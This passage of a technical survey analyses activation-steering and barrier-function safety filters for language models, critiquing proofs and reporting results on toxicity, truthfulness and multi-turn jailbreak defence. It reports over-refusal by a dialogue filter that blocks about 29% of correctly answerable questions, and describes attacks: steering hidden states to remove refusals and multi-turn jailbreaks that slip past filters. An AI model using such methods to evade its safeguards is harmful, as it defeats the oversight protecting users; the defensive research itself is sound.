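ODESteer, the method from Zhao et al. that follows the gradient of a log-likelihood ratio, uses yet another kind of time. They observe that activation addition, h + T v(h), is a single step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically:

h' = v(h)

Many small steps can follow a curve, which one large step in the starting direction cannot. The time T measures only the strength of steering, not progress through layers or tokens. If the wanted and unwanted hidden states both follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction, the gradient of the log ratio equals the difference of their averages everywhere, so fixed steering is exact and small steps add nothing. ODESteer uses polynomial features so that the direction can vary with the hidden state.

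Zhao et al. call the log ratio a barrier function, but their condition differs from the one used in robotics. It requires the log ratio to rise at every state, so the method keeps pushing states that are already in the desirable region. They also conclude that every path eventually enters the region, which does not follow, because the log ratio can keep rising ever more slowly and level off below zero. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, derive the log ratio as a limiting case of a different optimisation problem, which restricts hidden states to a sphere. They report better results than earlier steering methods in nearly all their tests on four models.

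### Are layers close to linear?

None of these methods predicts what later layers will do to a correction. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do so with A-LQR, an adaptation of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller from 1960. They correct the hidden state of the latest token after every layer:

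h_(k+1) = φ_k(h_k) + u_k

The function φ_k is the layer itself, which is too complicated for anyone to solve the control problem exactly. But a small change δ to a layer's input changes its output by approximately A_k δ, where A_k is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. With 4,096 entries per hidden state, each Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries. Computing these for every token would be far too slow, so A-LQR needs one Jacobian per layer that works for most texts.

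Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by sampling 50 Jacobians at each layer. They scored how closely the directions each Jacobian amplified most matched those of the others, with 1 meaning that the directions and their strengths were the same. In early and late layers, the score reached about 0.8 even for unrelated prompts. In the middle layers it was lower, at about 0.5 even for prompts on the same topic. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where Cheng and Amo Alonso's probes were most accurate. The score also covers only the most amplified directions, which may not include the one a controller is meant to change.

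### Gains from a backward recursion

The regulator treats control as a trade-off. Let δ_k be the deviation from the desired state at layer k. The regulator minimises the sum over all layers of

δ_kᵀ Q δ_k + u_kᵀ R u_k

The matrix Q sets the price of deviations and R the price of interventions. With linear layers, the best correction is always a fixed matrix K_k, called the gain, times the deviation:

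u_k = −K_k δ_k

The gains come from a recursion that starts at the last layer and works backward. At each layer, a matrix S_k collects the cost that a deviation there will cause from that point on. When every quantity is a single number, the recursion is

K_k = A_k S_(k+1) / (S_(k+1) + R)

S_k = Q + A_k² S_(k+1) R / (S_(k+1) + R)

In a two-layer example, the first layer passes a deviation on unchanged (A₁ = 1) and the second doubles it (A₂ = 2). If Q = R = 1, then S₃ = 1. For the second layer, K₂ = 2 × 1/2 = 1 and S₂ = 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3. For the first, K₁ = 3/4.

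Suppose the state starts 4 units below the target, at δ₁ = −4. The first correction is 0.75 × 4 = 3, so δ₂ = −4 + 3 = −1. The second layer doubles this to −2, and the second correction adds 1, which leaves δ₃ = −1. The table compares this with three other strategies:

| Strategy | First correction | δ₂ | Second correction | δ₃ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | −4 | 0 | −8 | 96 |
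| Correct only at the second layer | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 64 |
| Remove the whole deviation at once | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 28 |

The regulator corrects strongly at the first layer because the second layer doubles any deviation that remains. If the second layer halved deviations instead, K₁ would be about 0.53 and the first correction about 2.1. The regulator leaves some deviation at the end because removing the last unit would raise the penalty on interventions by more than it would lower the penalty on deviations. A higher Q relative to R would shrink the remaining deviation but require larger interventions.

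### The setpoint

A-LQR still needs a target, called the setpoint. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the difference between the average hidden states of wanted and unwanted examples. They call its length μ_k and its direction v_k. The feature strength of a hidden state is its component along this direction, v_k·h_k, and the target is

β_k = λ μ_k

where λ is a single number that the user chooses for all layers. The controller then applies

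u_k = (β_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

The error in brackets depends on the current hidden state, so this is feedback. The other factor, K_k v_k, is a fixed vector that a developer can compute in advance. A-LQR therefore applies a fixed steering vector at each layer, with a strength that varies with the measured error, and the recursion determines that vector. Skifstad and colleagues list the memory needed for the gain matrices as a limitation, but for a single feature a developer could store one vector per layer instead.

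λ has no natural default. Suppose toxic texts have an average strength of 10 at some layer and harmless texts 14, so the difference μ is 4. With λ = 1, the target is 4, which would push a harmless text past the toxic average. Matching the harmless average would take a λ of 3.5. At another layer, where toxic texts average 2 and harmless texts 8, it would take a λ of about 1.33. One λ can't suit both layers, so users have to tune it by experiment. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that results are sensitive to λ, Q and R.

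### How far the state can stray

Skifstad and colleagues bound how far a controlled hidden state can stray from the average path of the wanted examples. Here δ_k is the deviation from that path:

‖δ_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_(k,1)‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ_(i<k) ‖Φ_(k,i+1)‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½ L_i ‖δ_i‖²)

The matrix Φ_(k,i) is the product of A − K over the layers from i to k − 1, so it describes how much of a deviation at layer i remains at layer k with control applied. The term ε_i appears because an average of hidden states does not follow the layer equations. The constant L_i measures how strongly layer i curves away from its linear approximation.

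In the two-layer example, A − K is 0.25 at the first layer and 1 at the second, so the initial deviation of 4 shrinks to 1. If the first layer also had an approximation error of 0.5, the final deviation could be as large as 1.5. The bound shrinks with depth when the controlled layers remove more deviation than the approximation errors add.

The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated L_i from the largest curvature in a sample, so the bound could fail for a text outside that sample. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the average path, while A-LQR, the controller they deploy, responds only to the error along v_k. A corollary about feature strength assumes that the average path has exactly the target strength at every layer, which a single λ does not ensure.

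### Results on toxicity, truthfulness and refusal

For toxicity, each model continued 1,000 sentence openings in each of five runs. Skifstad and colleagues added a baseline called Setpoint-PID, which tracks the same target as A-LQR with a simpler PID controller and measures the error during generation. The table gives the share of toxic continuations:

| Model | Unsteered | PID Steering | ODESteer | Setpoint-PID | A-LQR |
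|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.58% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.68% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | not tested | not tested | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The paper's text reports a reduction of about 30 to more than 50 times, but these figures give 17 to 43 times. A-LQR still has the lowest share on all four models, but on the two Qwen models its lead is within the variation between runs. On Qwen-2.5-14B, activation addition reached 0.16% but cut MMLU accuracy from 79.4% to 61.2%. On Qwen-2.5-32B, Setpoint-PID came close to A-LQR. On Gemma, A-LQR made the text less natural than any other method. The text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a second language model predicts it, rose from 8.95 to 12.26. The baselines do not include LiSeCo.

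PID Steering did worse here than in its original tests. Mean-AcT beat it on Gemma, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither method reduced toxicity.

For truthfulness, Skifstad and colleagues used TruthfulQA. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. The last column gives accuracy on the MMLU exam without steering and with A-LQR:

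| Model | Unsteered | ODESteer | Setpoint-PID | A-LQR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | not tested | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

A-LQR has the highest score on every model, though only narrowly on Llama. On the two Qwen models, it lowered the general knowledge score by about seven points. The table leaves out PID Steering because the paper gives identical truthfulness figures and standard deviations for it on Gemma and Llama, which is probably a copying error. The same is true of Linear-AcT.

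Skifstad and colleagues tested refusal only as an attacker would, by steering five models to answer 104 harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, A-LQR reduced refusals from 100% to zero, but the model gave a harmful answer to only 14% of the requests. Its other replies neither refused nor provided what the user had asked for. A version that corrects every token position, including those in the prompt, raised the share of harmful answers to 77%. Across the five models, this version produced harmful answers to between 77% and 97% of the requests, compared with 13% to 91% for an existing method that rotates hidden states. These results show that anyone who can edit the hidden states can use the same controller to remove a model's safeguards. They give no evidence that it could defend a model against adversarial prompts.

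### Tracking a target and guarding a boundary

A-LQR tracks a target, whereas LiSeCo with a single threshold guards a boundary. Suppose that a feature strength of at least 2 is safe and a tracker aims for 4. If both controllers achieve their aim exactly, they treat three states as follows:

| Strength before | After guarding | After tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

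The guard does not change safe states, which protects ordinary text. But it moves every unsafe state onto the boundary, where a small error in the probe matters most. It also makes whatever correction is needed to enforce its limit, even if that ruins the text.

The tracker keeps states away from the boundary and gives the user finer control. In one experiment, Skifstad and colleagues had models continue "Once upon a time" and used λ to adjust how often a chosen concept appeared. But the tracker also alters harmless text. It pulls a state at 6 back towards the boundary, because it counts too much of a good feature as an error. Replacing the error with max(0, β_k − v_k·h_k) would prevent this, but it would make the controller nonlinear, and the recursion would no longer give the best gains.

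Whether a controller acts as a tracker or a guard depends on its settings as well as its formula. LiSeCo becomes a tracker when the user sets its upper and lower limits close together, as Cheng and Amo Alonso did in some tests. A tracker can serve as a guard if its target is inside the safe set and farther from the boundary than the tracker's largest possible error. For example, if the boundary is at 2 and the target is at 4, the error must stay below 2. Choosing such a margin with confidence for A-LQR would require a bound on the tracking error of the controller it actually uses.

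## Safety proofs for an idealised transformer

BarrierSteer's proof assumes that the filter sets the motion of the hidden state directly, and A-LQR's bound depends on a linear approximation of the layers. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) instead write equations for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and try to prove that a safety filter for these equations can always find a correction. Singh and colleagues build on this work with a filter that also keeps the hidden states some distance from the boundary. These are the field's most ambitious formal results, but they apply to an idealised model, and Silvestre and colleagues' central theorem holds in fewer cases than their paper claims.

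### Tokens on an ellipsoid

Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to keep them from growing too large. Silvestre and colleagues divide each vector y by a suitable length, which places it on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

yᵀ W y = 1

The matrix W sets the ellipsoid's shape. Layer normalisation, a common method, has a similar effect. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry. The first two operations give all vectors the same length, and the scaling stretches the resulting sphere into an ellipsoid.

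The proofs also treat depth as continuous time. Each layer adds a change to the hidden states, so a stack of many layers with small changes resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) uses the same idealisation.

Finally, Silvestre and colleagues place an extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller move its hidden state at every depth. With k tokens in total, the equations for a model with one attention head are

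y₁' = Π u

y_i' = Π [ Σ_j p_ij U y_j + F(y_i) ] for every other token i

Here Π removes any motion that would leave the ellipsoid, and p_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The matrix U transforms what the token receives, and F is the feedforward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. The full model has several heads, and its weights can change with depth. The input u enters linearly and only in the first line, so the system has the form f(x) + g(x)u that barrier theory requires.

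Controlling only the first token leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) also give some theoretical support for this choice in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*. They report that every token converges to the first one from nearly all starting positions if U is the identity matrix, there is no feedforward part, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

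### A barrier for the rate of change

Since the last token's hidden state, y_k, determines the next prediction, Silvestre and colleagues assume a smooth function s(y_k) that gives the toxicity of the text with the predicted token appended. If q is the highest score allowed, then

b = q − s(y_k)

The controller can change the score b only indirectly. It moves the first token, which changes what the last token receives through attention and so changes the last token's velocity. This affects b's rate of change first and b itself only afterwards. Control theorists say that b has relative degree two, because the input first appears in b's second derivative. The robot with mass had the same problem, since braking changes its speed immediately but its position only over time.

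A second-order barrier deals with this by adding the rate of change to the quantity it protects:

b₁ = b' + α b

As long as b₁ is zero or positive, b satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. The filter keeps b₁ from falling too fast by applying the same kind of condition to it:

b₁' ≥ −α₁ b₁

The input does appear in b₁', so the filter can enforce this. For the robot with mass, b = 10 − x gives b₁ = −v + α(10 − x). At x = 8 with both constants at 0.5, b₁ is 1 − v. At speed 0.5, the filter lets the robot hold its speed or slow down, but not speed up. At speed 1, where b₁ = 0, the robot has to brake at 0.5 or harder. At speed 2, full braking would still stop it exactly at the wall, but b₁ is already −1, so the state is outside the set that the proof covers.

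The safe set for a second-order barrier contains only states where both b and b₁ are zero or positive. A prompt can therefore have an acceptable toxicity score and still fall outside the guarantee because the score is rising too fast.

### Almost any weights, at a given state

The filter can find a correction if moving the first token changes b₁' at all. Silvestre and colleagues therefore calculate how the last token's velocity depends on the position of the first. For one attention head, and before projection onto the ellipsoid, the answer is the matrix

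M = p U [ I + (y₁ − ȳ) y_kᵀ K ]

where p is the share of attention that the last token pays to the first, ȳ is the attention-weighted average of all the tokens, and the matrix K determines how much attention tokens pay to one another. The identity matrix I accounts for the change in what the first token passes on. The other term accounts for the change in how the last token divides its attention.

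The proof uses the determinant of M, which is zero only if M maps some direction of movement to zero. When K = 0 and U = I, attention is equal and M is p times the identity matrix, so its determinant is not zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution miss with probability one. Since the determinant is not zero everywhere, almost every choice of attention weights gives an invertible M at any given state. A result like this, with only negligible exceptions, is called a genericity result.

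A token's influence can be nonzero but still tiny. When attention is spread equally over k tokens, the first token's influence is proportional to 1/k. Its influence is therefore a hundred times smaller in a 1,000-token prompt than in a 10-token prompt, and the input must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

### Positions without influence

An invertible M is not enough, because the first token can move only along the ellipsoid. The simplest case has two tokens on a circle at angles θ₁ and θ₂, with equal attention, U = I and no feedforward part. The last token then moves at the rate

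θ₂' = ½ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

A small change in θ₁ changes this rate by ½ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) times the change in θ₁. When the tokens are 90 degrees apart, the cosine is zero and the input has no immediate effect on the last token's velocity. The determinant of M doesn't reveal this problem, because M is always half the identity matrix and its determinant is always ¼.

Changing the weights doesn't avoid this problem. If every token except the first is held fixed, b' is a smooth function of the first token's position on a closed surface, so it has a maximum. At that maximum, the derivative of b' with respect to the first token's position is zero, so the input drops out of the condition on b₁'. Some of these maxima always lie in the safe set, because moving the first token to where b' is highest can only raise b₁. The theorem of Silvestre and colleagues requires the first token to be able to change the last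 token's velocity in every direction throughout the safe set. No transformer of this kind meets that requirement unless the classifier's gradient is zero throughout the safe set.

The genericity result applies to one state at a time, and the exceptional weights differ from state to state, so it does not show that almost every model is free of exceptional states. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues omit this restriction when they summarise the result as showing that a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of weights.

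The gap can make safety impossible. Suppose that the feedforward part adds a constant push of 0.8 to the last token on the circle:

θ₂' = ½ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + 0.8

The first token can pull back at a rate of at most 0.5, so θ₂ always rises at 0.3 or faster. If the toxicity score is 1 − cos θ₂ and the limit is 0.5, the last token is safe within 60 degrees of zero. Starting from zero, it passes 60 degrees within 3.5 units of time whatever the controller does. This contradicts the main corollary of Silvestre and colleagues, which states that b is a valid second-order barrier for almost every choice of attention weights. Slightly different weights would give the same outcome, so the example is not one of the negligible exceptions. Their input can move the first token at any speed, but that token's pull on the last one is limited.

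### Where the score is flat

The classifier causes a similar difficulty. A smooth score on a closed surface has a minimum and a maximum, and its gradient is zero at both. If the last token is at such a point, changing its velocity does not immediately change b', so the condition again does not depend on the input. The minimum lies deep inside the safe set, but losing control can be harmful even there. *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) gives an example from mechanics.

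A robot with mass moves between walls at −1 and 1, and b = 1 − x². In the middle, b' is zero at any speed, so b₁ is positive even for a robot that is racing towards a wall. The input has no effect on b₁' there, and the second-order condition reduces to

v² ≤ α α₁ / 2

With both constants at 1, every speed above 0.71 violates the condition, and no acceleration can correct it. The paper solves this by giving each wall its own barrier. The problem is general. *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) points out that any single smooth barrier for a closed and bounded safe set has a point inside the set where its gradient is zero.

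Silvestre and colleagues allow such points only in the interior of the safe set. They choose α₁ large enough that the condition holds there without any input, which corresponds to allowing higher speeds in the middle of the corridor. However, the filter then lets b₁ fall quickly and therefore intervenes late.

Singh and colleagues restrict the guarantee to an operating domain D, where the classifier's gradient is not zero and the first token has influence. They note that D must exclude a neighbourhood of every point where the score is flat. One such point is the minimum of the toxicity score, so the guarantee does not cover the safest states. The guarantee also no longer holds for a trajectory that passes through an excluded neighbourhood.

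They also state that the genericity result holds for one state at a time and that a developer has to check a particular model throughout D. Their procedure checks that the determinant of M is not zero, but this would miss the positions 90 degrees apart on the circle. A correct check would have to include the restriction to the surface and cover a continuous region with thousands of dimensions per token. Testing individual states cannot cover such a region.

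### A guaranteed distance from the boundary

An ordinary barrier leaves no buffer, since it lets b come arbitrarily close to zero. To provide one, Singh and colleagues choose a margin ε and use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as b falls towards ε:

V(b) = ln( b / (b − ε) )

The filter has to bring V down towards its value at a target distance b_c, which is larger than ε:

V' ≤ −β ( V(b) − V(b_c) )

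V could not be kept at a target of zero. It reaches zero only as b goes to infinity, but b can never exceed q because toxicity scores are never negative.

The condition translates into a minimum rate of change for b. With the settings from their simulation, ε = 0.1, b_c = 0.3 and β = 2, it works out as follows:

| Distance b | V(b) | Requirement on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | may fall at up to 0.73 |
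| 0.30 | 0.41 | may not fall |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | must rise at 0.115 or faster |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | must rise at 0.044 or faster |

An ordinary barrier condition with α = 1 would still let b fall at a rate of 0.2 when b is 0.20.

Because b has relative degree two, the filter enforces this requirement through a condition on b₁'. As with an ordinary barrier, the allowed inputs form a half-space, and the same closed-form formula gives the correction. Singh and colleagues prove that, for as long as the state stays in D,

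b(t) ≥ min( b(0), b_c )

They call this the clearance floor. A trajectory that starts at 0.45 never falls below 0.3, and one that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2. The initial state must meet the requirement on the rate of change. A developer can check this before generation starts, but the method does not handle prompts that fail the check.

An ordinary second-order barrier can provide the same floor if the designer lowers the toxicity limit by b_c. It stops a trajectory that starts on the safe side of this stricter limit from crossing it, and brings one that starts between the two limits back towards the stricter one. The barrier Lyapunov function differs in how strongly it makes the filter react at each distance.

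### Disturbances and stand-in classifiers

A designer can use the margin to calculate how much error the filter can tolerate. Singh and colleagues add a disturbance of size at most δ to the input. If L is the largest influence the input has on b₁' anywhere in the region, the disturbance can lower b₁' by at most Lδ. A designer who knows L and δ can tighten the constraint by Lδ and keep the same floor.

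Without tightening, the floor drops gradually as the disturbance grows. In the simplest version, the filter tolerates disturbances up to a budget of

δ* = (highest required rate of rise) / L

With the settings above, the highest required rate is about 0.117, so the budget would be about 0.117 if L were 1. A disturbance of 0.1 would lower the floor from 0.3 to about 0.23.

The budget covers only errors in the input, such as a correction that the software applies inaccurately. Errors in the equations for the other tokens affect b' directly, where the input can't cancel them. For a language model, these errors may well be larger. Singh and colleagues outline how to handle them but don't claim a theorem.

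The theory also requires a classifier with continuous second derivatives, which many neural networks lack. The filter can instead use a smooth approximation whose score differs from the original's by at most η everywhere on the surface. If the filter keeps the approximation's score at least ε from the limit, the original's score stays at least ε − η from it. For example, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, that distance is at least 0.06.

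However, η may be large for the kind of score that Silvestre and colleagues describe. A small change in the last hidden state can switch the most probable next token from one word to another. If the text scores 0.1 with one word and 0.9 with the other, any continuous stand-in must be wrong by at least 0.4 near the switch. With a limit of 0.5, a margin larger than 0.4 would permit only scores below 0.1. A designer could get a smooth function by averaging the scores over all possible next tokens, but the average can be low even when there is a small chance of a very toxic word.

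### Two tokens on a circle

Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments and leave the controller's design to future work. Singh and colleagues simulate both filters on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens on a circle. The score depends only on the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. The limit on this angle is 60 degrees, the margin begins at about 53 degrees, and the target distance corresponds to about 37 degrees.

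They ran 150 trials without disturbances and 40 for each size of disturbance, which they chose adversarially:

| Measure | Second-order barrier | Barrier Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the limit | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach to the limit | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials over the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Trials over the limit, δ = 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Trials over the limit, δ = 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
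| Typical size of the input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter keeps the state away from the limit and tolerates moderate disturbances better than an ordinary barrier, but its inputs are about 56 times larger. The comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary barrier enforces only the limit itself, while the new filter targets a distance of 0.3 from it. An ordinary barrier with a limit stricter by 0.3 would have been a better baseline.

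In two of the 150 undisturbed trials (1.3%), b fell below the margin of 0.1, although the theorem rules this out. With a disturbance of 0.1, this happened in 42% of trials. Singh and colleagues suggest that the undisturbed failures occurred because the input was updated at intervals, whereas the proof assumes continuous updates. They have not tested this explanation with shorter intervals.

Another possible cause is that the first token can't affect the last one's velocity at some positions. Every model with two tokens on a circle has such positions, and near them the closed-form formula divides by a number close to zero, which would also help explain the large inputs. An input of 24.2 turns the first token almost four times around the circle per unit of time. A real model would need about 240 layers per unit of time to keep the change below 0.1 radians per layer.

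### From the equations to a real model

Some evidence suggests that such equations broadly describe real transformers. They predict that all tokens eventually converge to the same vector if the network is deep enough. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe tests of this on GPT-2 XL, with 100 random prompts of 200 tokens. Since the model has a fixed number of layers, the researchers repeatedly fed its final hidden states back into the first layer. The tokens converged with and without the feedforward parts, and in one example sentence nearly every token decoded to the word "The" after four passes.

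In *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, Altafini (2026) finds that a model with separate layers has the same kinds of equilibria as the continuous one. In a simplified case with equal attention, his convergence proof requires the change per layer to stay below a certain size. Long-run behaviour is a weak test for a safety filter, though, because the filter needs accurate predictions at every depth of a single pass.

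The continuous approximation works best when the weights change gradually from layer to layer. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that, for a fixed, smoothly varying set of weights, adding layers can make the approximation error as small as desired. For learned weights, the known convergence results need further assumptions, such as a training penalty on weights that change too quickly between layers. Ordinary language models have a few dozen layers and are usually trained without such a penalty.

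The ellipsoid also fits many current models poorly. The equations follow the original transformer of 2017, which normalises the hidden state itself. Llama and many other recent models normalise only the copy that enters each part of a layer, so the hidden state can grow as it passes through the network.

The proofs also use the same score at every layer, even though a set of states that is safe at one layer is generally not safe at another. The filter may therefore correct a state that later layers would have made harmless, or accept one that later layers will turn into a toxic word.

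Even a perfect guarantee for one pass would cover only one prediction, because these proofs, like BarrierSteer's, do not extend past the random sampling of a token. The sampled token may differ from the one the classifier scored, and the next pass may start with b or b₁ below zero before the controller has acted.

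## Barriers for whole conversations and for agents

Even a filter that kept every token's hidden state in the safe set could miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a shopping agent with a budget of $50 could buy five items at $12 each, spending $60 in total even though no single purchase is a problem. A conversation can likewise drift from harmless questions to a harmful request in steps so small that none stands out.

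Hidden states also drift over the course of a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines how a model's representation of the same tokens changes with the number of turns. According to the summary in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the model's representations of its own final reply move towards the region of harmless single-turn exchanges as turns accumulate, which helps explain why circuit breakers fail against multi-turn jailbreaks. A token-level barrier like those in *BarrierSteer* could fail in the same way, because its score might stay positive while the text became harmful. Condensing the conversation into a single prompt produced similar representations, so the content seems to matter more than the number of turns.

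### A state for the conversation

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat each dialogue turn as one time step. Their filter checks each user message before the language model answers, and blocks the message if the answer is likely to be harmful. The filter doesn't use the hidden states of the model it protects, so it also works with models whose weights are not public.

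Instead, a small separate network turns each message and each reply into a vector of 768 numbers, called a sentence embedding. Let u_k be the embedding of the user's message at turn k and z_k the embedding of the reply. Two further networks, f and g, model the conversation:

x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k)

z_k ≈ g(x_k, u_k)

The vector x_k is the state after turn k, and it starts at zero. Training adjusts f and g until g predicts the embeddings of the actual replies, so the state must retain the context needed for those predictions.

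The replies are only training targets. At run time the state depends on the user's messages alone, so the filter computes the same state for two models that answer those messages quite differently. The training replies all came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so using the filter on other models in effect assumes that they would answer much as it did.

### From a predictor to a barrier

To obtain labels, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate every reply from 1 to 5, and they counted only a 5 as unsafe. A safety predictor then estimates the probability P of each rating from the previous state and the new message, before the reply exists. Its score is

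h(x_(k−1), u_k) = P(5) − max { P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4) }

The sign convention for h is the opposite of b's, so a negative h means safe. The score is the probability of the unsafe rating minus that of the most probable safe rating, which makes the filter conservative. If the predictor gives 28% to a rating of 5 and 18% to each of the other four, h is 0.10 and the filter blocks the message, even though the predicted chance of a safe reply is 72%.

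The barrier function takes the worst case over the messages that a user might send next:

φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η

A state is safe if φ is negative, and the threshold η adds a margin. Under this definition, a conversation is unsafe if some plausible next message would lead to a harmful reply, even if every reply so far was harmless. Hu and colleagues prove that the replies stay safe if, at every turn, φ is negative at the current state and remains negative after any plausible message.

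The proof assumes that the predictor's ratings are correct. The maximum covers "all reasonable queries", which nobody can list, so the researchers also assume that the attack messages in their data are the worst possible. When running, the filter evaluates h only for the message the user sent, without computing φ, and blocks the message if h + η is zero or more.

That shortcut does little harm in a chat, because refusal is possible at every turn, just as the massless robot could always stop. But once the filter relies on refusal, its safety depends entirely on the predictor's accuracy.

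### What the training teaches

The training data are 5,327 attack conversations, of which 2,254 succeeded. The networks are trained to predict replies and ratings and to minimise two hinge losses. The first loss is meant to keep h negative on safe turns, and the second penalises positive h in the early turns of every conversation, including attacks that later succeed.

Unlike BRT-Align, the dialogue filter therefore learns to accept the early turns and react near the end. The early-turn loss still helps, since removing it raised the success rate of one attack family, ActorAttack, against Llama-3-8B from 12.0% to 24.5%.

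Because GPT-4o rates each reply separately, a conversation counts as harmful only if at least one reply is rated 5. The method therefore covers drift that ends in a harmful reply, but not harm spread across several replies that each look acceptable.

### Attack success and false alarms

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, with at most eight turns per conversation and GPT-4o again as the judge. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it. The first three rows use η = 0.001.

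| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 40.5% → 15.0% | 7.8% → 9.6% |
| Phi-4 | 40.5% → 1.5% | 38.0% → 15.5% | 33.0% → 12.0% | 8.7% → 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

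Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to refuse the same attacks worked less well, leaving success rates of 7.0%, 26.5% and 44.0% and raising over-refusal to 21.7%. The filter also generalized to attacks missing from its training data. When trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day, it limited their success rates on Llama-3-8B to 17.5% and 15.0%.

The XSTest figures understate how often the filter blocks harmless questions. On the MMLU exam, where a blocked question counts as a wrong answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 46.7% at η = 0.001. The filter therefore blocked about 29% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. The share was also 28% or 29% on four other models, as expected from a filter that does not use the model's replies. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions that were new to the filter and come without context.

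Such a small threshold has a large effect because many scores are close to zero. In one attack conversation in the paper, four of the seven scores are within 0.0011 of zero. The hinge losses may be the cause, since training used η = 0 and a score just below zero already satisfies them. SaP's loss avoids this by requiring a margin. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise. Their results at neighbouring settings suggest that this would still block between 9% and 15% of the questions Llama-3-8B answers correctly.

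The predictor was also tested as a detector of harmful prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It scored 0.81 on HarmBench, 0.75 on AegisSafetyTest and 0.57 on WildGuardTest. LLaMA Guard, which has about 60 times as many parameters, scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.56. In this test the detector flagged every prompt with a predicted rating other than 1, so the scores don't measure how the filter performs at its normal setting.

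### Tests against other attacks

One experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo used an attack that takes the filter into account. At each turn, it generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest h. It succeeded against the filter 43.5% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the filter is most likely to block the message with the highest h, so someone trying to get past it would want a low h.

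In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) independently tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B with η = 0. Across seven attack families, the filter lowered average attack success from 74.9% to 50.6%. Four of the five other existing defences tested did better. The filter held two families to 7.5% success each, but two others still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

The two studies agree where they overlap, both finding that at η = 0 the filter prevented only about a fifth of the Crescendo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The poor average comes largely from attack families that Hu and colleagues did not report on. The filter interfered little with the harmless requests in XSTest, where the model fully answered 92.4% of prompts, compared with 92.8% without a defence. On PHTest, a second set of harmless requests, the share fell from 93.2% to 82.5%. With STAIR, the existing defence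 that stopped the most attacks, the model fully answered only 62.0% of XSTest prompts and 44.1% of PHTest prompts.

### When refusing is not safe

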